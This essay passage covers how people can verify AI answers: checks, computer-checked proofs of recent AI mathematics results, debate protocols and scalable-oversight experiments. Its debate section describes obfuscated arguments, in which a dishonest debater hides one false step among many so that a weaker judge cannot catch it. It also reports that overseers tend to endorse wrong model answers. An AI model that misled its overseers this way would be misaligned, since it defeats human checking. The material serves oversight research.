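- *Endorsement after reflection* means that people hear a verdict and the reasons for it, think for as long as they like, and still agree.

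The value of a check depends on how often it rejects wrong answers. If an answer passes, the odds that it is right change by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × Pr(pass | right) / Pr(pass | wrong)

Suppose an answer is as likely to be right as wrong. If it passes a mechanical check that accepts every right answer and one in a thousand wrong ones, its chance of being right rises to 99.9%. If thoughtful experts endorse 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, their endorsement raises that chance only to 60%.

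Endorsement can be even weaker evidence for a predicted idealized verdict. If the predictor has forecast the panel correctly, the panel will endorse the verdict after deliberating whether or not it is true, so both probabilities of endorsement are 1 and the odds that the verdict is true don't change. In the 100-question example, the idealized panel would endorse all 100 of its verdicts, including the 8 wrong ones. Endorsement can reveal a bad forecast of the panel but not a mistake by the panel, so it doesn't verify the verdict.

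Endorsement is the proper test only if the right answer to a question is whatever people would accept on reflection, as some philosophers believe is true of questions about values. Even then, people have to decide which kind of reflection counts.

### Which questions allow which check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar contrast in an essay on having AI systems do AI safety research. Some work is easy to evaluate because people need only check whether a number went up. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the far future, they can't rely on experiments or formal proofs, so they have to judge the work by thinking about it. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress in conceptual research.

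| Question | Strongest check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the prime factors of a 270-digit number? | Mechanical | Nothing |
| Is this theorem true? | Mechanical, once someone has written the proof in a formal language | Whether the formal statement matches what people meant |
| Is this retina swollen? | Later outcome | How thick a retina must be to count as swollen |
| Does the premise about the aunt contain an "ought"? | Argument followed step by step | How much the answer matters to the wider dispute |
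| What was this cardiac patient's chance of recovery? | Endorsement after reflection | Whether the estimate is right |
| How much does this objection damage a moral theory? | Endorsement after reflection | Whether the rating is right, or whether any rating could be |

The table doesn't divide neatly into science and philosophy. Recovery from cardiac arrest is an empirical matter, but no experiment can settle this patient's case, and philosophers can sometimes settle a point of logic to everyone's satisfaction.

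### Proofs that people confirmed before they understood them

The clearest examples of answers that experts could confirm but had not found are recent results in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of constraints in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from systems in which almost none can. This means that an efficient method for distinguishing them would also solve a huge range of other problems that seem intractable.

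The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the released proofs had been understood by anyone yet. But this proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the result for years, could not read the paper without AI help and found its central construction bizarre and completely new. She had always believed the conjecture, while many of her colleagues had doubted it.

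Another result in the release contradicted what most researchers had expected. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable classical look-up table. The model's answer was yes. A system that predicted experts' current verdicts would probably have wrongly answered no.

An idealized panel might have reached some of these answers, but it would have needed far more than a week. According to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on problems related to the Unique Games Conjecture. In September he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement. By contrast, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result in the October release used about as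 much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

Lean checks a proof as a long series of elementary steps, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, in which case Lean verifies a different theorem. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a careless statement about differences might be much easier to prove than the intended one. An expert has to check the statement and its definitions, but this usually takes far less time than checking the proof.

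A correctly translated statement may also differ from the question people most wanted answered. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, with a Lean version, that the equations of fluid motion can break down. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a computer-checkable proof in November that needs no outside force.

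Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that only about a third of the October results came with formal proofs. Readers had to follow the other arguments themselves, and such arguments can contain mistakes that a computer would catch. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 the day after their release because of sign errors. Human-written proofs also contain mistakes. When the start-up Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors, all correctable, in 47 published papers.

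Writing proofs that a computer can check is also getting faster. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company could do the same work in 30 hours. Earlier attempts were less reliable. In May, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors.

### Checking every step without understanding

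A reader can confirm a proof without learning much from it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a new proof, then being unable to explain the intuition behind it when his supervisor asked. Fortnow also gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his field and instead trusted the people who wrote them and other readers. So even in mathematics, experts often trust a proof because someone else has checked it.

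People can come to understand an answer after an AI has produced it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding its main ideas.

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, changed its rules for 2027 because authors can now use AI to solve important problems that they don't understand. Each author may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors must also supply a video explaining the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the video is mainly meant to ensure that the authors understand their result and can present it properly. Reviewers still judge the paper itself,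 and may use language models to help check its correctness.

Human attention is now a large part of what verification requires. The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and STOC's public list for 2027 contains 1,665. STOC asks for videos of 20 to 30 minutes, so watching them all would take 555 to 833 hours.

People would need something similar to act on predicted verdicts in medicine and ethics. A doctor who knows only that a predictor has a good record can follow its advice, but has to know the reason for the advice to notice that an unusual patient is an exception.

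### What trained the model that found the proofs

The proofs show that people can verify answers they could not find. They would also be evidence for predicting idealized verdicts if the model had learned to find proofs by predicting what mathematicians would say, but if it learned from a program that checks whether proofs are correct, they are evidence for a different method.

OpenAI has published little that would settle this. It released estimates of the computing used, statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but its announcement doesn't describe the training signal. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* adds only that training began on 28 August 2026, about a week before the model solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

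*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean. So the agents had found the argument before Lean checked all of it, though they may have used partial checks along the way. The model's earlier training may also have relied on problems with checkable answers, which laboratories commonly use to train reasoning models.

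The difference matters most where experts are wrong. On the question about quantum computers and look-up tables, a checking program would reward a correct proof of "yes" whatever anyone expected, whereas training on experts' verdicts would penalize "yes" until the experts changed their minds. Mathematicians contributed to the result, since the model had learned from their papers, but a model can use their knowledge and methods without reproducing their opinions on open questions.

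### Debate before a weaker judge

Most questions that people would put to an expert panel have no proof that a computer could check. A model can still give its reasons, but a weaker reader may not notice their flaws. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them unaided.

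Debate can save the judge a lot of work, as the earlier chess example shows. White can force checkmate in two moves, but asking about every possible continuation takes 27,930 questions. In a debate, one model names White's first move, its opponent names Black's best reply, and the first model names the move that gives checkmate. The judge checks only these three moves and the final position. Black has a reply that prevents this checkmate only if the first model's claim that White can force it is false, and the opponent can then find that reply.

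Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved a general result of this kind. Many hard questions have the same form as the chess problem:

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … φ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

In words, there is a first move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on, that makes φ true. One debater chooses the values after ∃ ("there is"), the other chooses those after ∀ ("for every"), and the judge only has to check φ at the end. If both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. If a single model presented a finished proof instead, the same judge could settle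 only problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption because finding the best move can take far more computing power than any debater has. Debaters can exploit this gap with *obfuscated arguments*, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters.

Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. One of these assertions is false. The opponent can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but would have to factor it to find the false assertion. If the opponent challenges a range at random, the debater will be defending a true assertion 999 times out of 1,000, and will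 look honest.

In this case the judge could run the quick test too. But in a dispute about economics or ethics, the opponent might have only a well-founded suspicion that one of a thousand steps is wrong. The judge can't treat that suspicion as a refutation, because a dishonest debater could claim the same suspicion about any long argument, including a correct one.

### Putting a probability on every step

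In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer called *prover–estimator debate*. The prover breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a sub-claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim in the same way until it reaches something the judge can check.

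In the example, the estimator can give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong. But the estimates together don't support the prover's claim, because if the sub-claims were independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore resist the false argument without finding its flaw.

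Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as the opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of its sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion. A correct argument that depends on every one of 1,000 steps isn't stable, because a dishonest estimator could lower the probability of each step by 0.1%, and the prover would struggle to show that any single reduction was wrong. An honest prover then has to look for an argument with more independent support, and there may not be one.

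Debate also has to end in something the judge can assess, as a chess debate does when it ends in checkmate. A debate about a moral theory may reach a few points of logic or fact that the judge can confirm, but somebody still has to decide how heavily those points count against the theory, and there the judge can only endorse one side's answer, not confirm it.

### Experiments with human judges

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can reach right answers with the help of a model that is often wrong. They used a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model is better than the participants at a task but worse than experts. The researchers then use experts or an answer key to check the participants' answers.

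One group answered 100 exam questions on specialist subjects. Another answered 100 questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Without the model, participants got 57.2% of the exam questions and 48.6% of the story questions right. When they could chat freely with the model, they did better than it did alone, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Model alone | People with the model |
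|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | 75% | 69% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation after arguments for both answers | 75% | 73% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 75% | 74% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research with guidance from the model | 75% | 73% |

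The experiment was small, with four participants for each task after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which nobody could tell them in a real case. Even when the group's pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99%, its answers were right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

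Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and proposed a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, scoring about 55. A model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. If the person copies the model's answers to the other 60 instead of guessing, the pair scores 40 + 36 = 76, although nobody has evaluated any of the model's arguments. Once a model knows everything the person knows, this strategy scores no better than the model alone.

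The data fit this explanation, because participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers on the exam questions, compared with 5.6 in those that led to wrong answers. But the strategy couldn't have worked on the stories, which participants had no time to read in full. Instead, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text. The gain on the stories is better evidence of real checking, and it came on the task where participants had something to check the model against.

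Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the main one, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. They gave an initial probability, saw the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the freelancers also got a list of research questions from the model, meant to help them test its answer.

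The participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total and were no more accurate than the model they were checking. The suggestions didn't help. For the questions the model had answered wrongly, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Researching the answers even made people more confident in the model's wrong ones, though less so than in its right ones. Many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant found nothing that disputed the model's incorrect answer and concluded that it must be right. Participants ended up endorsing answers instead of checking them because they were looking for reasons to agree, and even a wrong answer on a technical subject usually has some.

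Reading arguments for both answers may reduce the problem. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, participants who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who first read arguments for each side were right 73% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the study, reports that seeing both sides improved accuracy specifically when the model was wrong.

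### Experiments with debate

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate with language models as judges. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and an equal or weaker model chose between them. The nine tasks, with 128 questions each, covered reading, mathematics, science, logic and images.

Debate beat *consultancy* on every task. In consultancy, one model argues for a randomly assigned answer, which makes it a weak baseline because the model argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges answering alone are a more useful baseline. Debate improved on that baseline when only the debaters could read a relevant text, but judges who could read the text themselves did better still. Debate had little or no advantage on tasks where the judge lacked skill instead of information.

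The results were more favourable when a model could choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant was equally persuasive whether its choice was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, judges became much better at rejecting wrong choices and only slightly worse at accepting right ones. Stronger debaters also made judges somewhat more accurate. However, Kenton and colleagues didn't train the debaters, and the theory guarantees accurate judgments only after training has made their play nearly optimal.

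The newest experiment with human judges, by Carro and colleagues, is more encouraging, because people became more accurate after reading a debate between two AI models. Since a model argued each side, people couldn't simply defer to the machine, so the arguments themselves must have helped. Still, over two-fifths of their final judgments were wrong. Debate of this kind gives people useful evidence but falls far short of verifying a verdict.

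Developers could use sandwiching to study predicted verdicts directly. They could show ordinary clinicians a forecast of the verdict a panel would reach after a week, along with arguments for and against the forecast, and ask whether they accept it. A separate panel would spend a week on the same case, and its verdict would show how often the clinicians recognize a bad forecast. To learn whether clinicians can also recognize when the panel is wrong, developers would need cases with known outcomes.

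### Which of the 12 corrections people could confirm

In the 100-question example, a perfect predictor disagrees with a large panel's present vote on 12 questions, so people know which verdicts to check. As noted earlier, people could eventually verify the answers to 7 of the 12. The table shows one way these might divide, with illustrative costs.

| Corrections | Available check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
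| 2 | Mechanical | Hours of computing, and an expert's morning to confirm that the formal statement is the right one |
| 3 | Later outcome | One scan each, or a wait of months or years |
| 2 | Argument followed step by step | Two experts for a day on each question, or 4 working days |
| 5 | Endorsement after reflection | Five experts for a week on each question, or 25 working weeks, without confirming any of the answers |

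The two corrections that rest on arguments are less secure than the five above them. Suppose a careful expert accepts 95% of sound arguments and 10% of flawed ones. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, one expert's approval raises that to about 90%. A second approval raises it to about 99% if the experts' mistakes are independent, but adds nothing if they overlook the same flaws.

People can still examine how the predictor reached the five corrections that nobody can confirm. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Tests of the process could show whether the predictor behaves the same way on checkable and uncheckable questions. If it does, its record on the checkable questions would be somewhat better evidence about its answers to the uncheckable ones.

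Checks are even more valuable when the predictor is imperfect. A predictor that makes 6 corrections and 6 new mistakes scores 80, the same as the large panel's vote, so accepting all its answers gains nothing. But if people can check 7 of its 12 disagreements with the panel, and find 4 corrections and 3 mistakes, they can accept the 4 corrections, keep the panel's present verdict on everything else, and score 84. They can therefore benefit from the predictor without verifying every answer, as long as they ignore its unverified disagreements.

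Checking the questions on which the panel's vote and the predicted verdict differ will never reveal the 8 mistakes that survive idealization, because the two match on those 8. People would have to check a random sample of the 88 questions on which the two agree, where about one answer in 11 is wrong. They would be most likely to discover one of these errors from a later outcome, such as a measurement that wasn't available when the panel deliberated.
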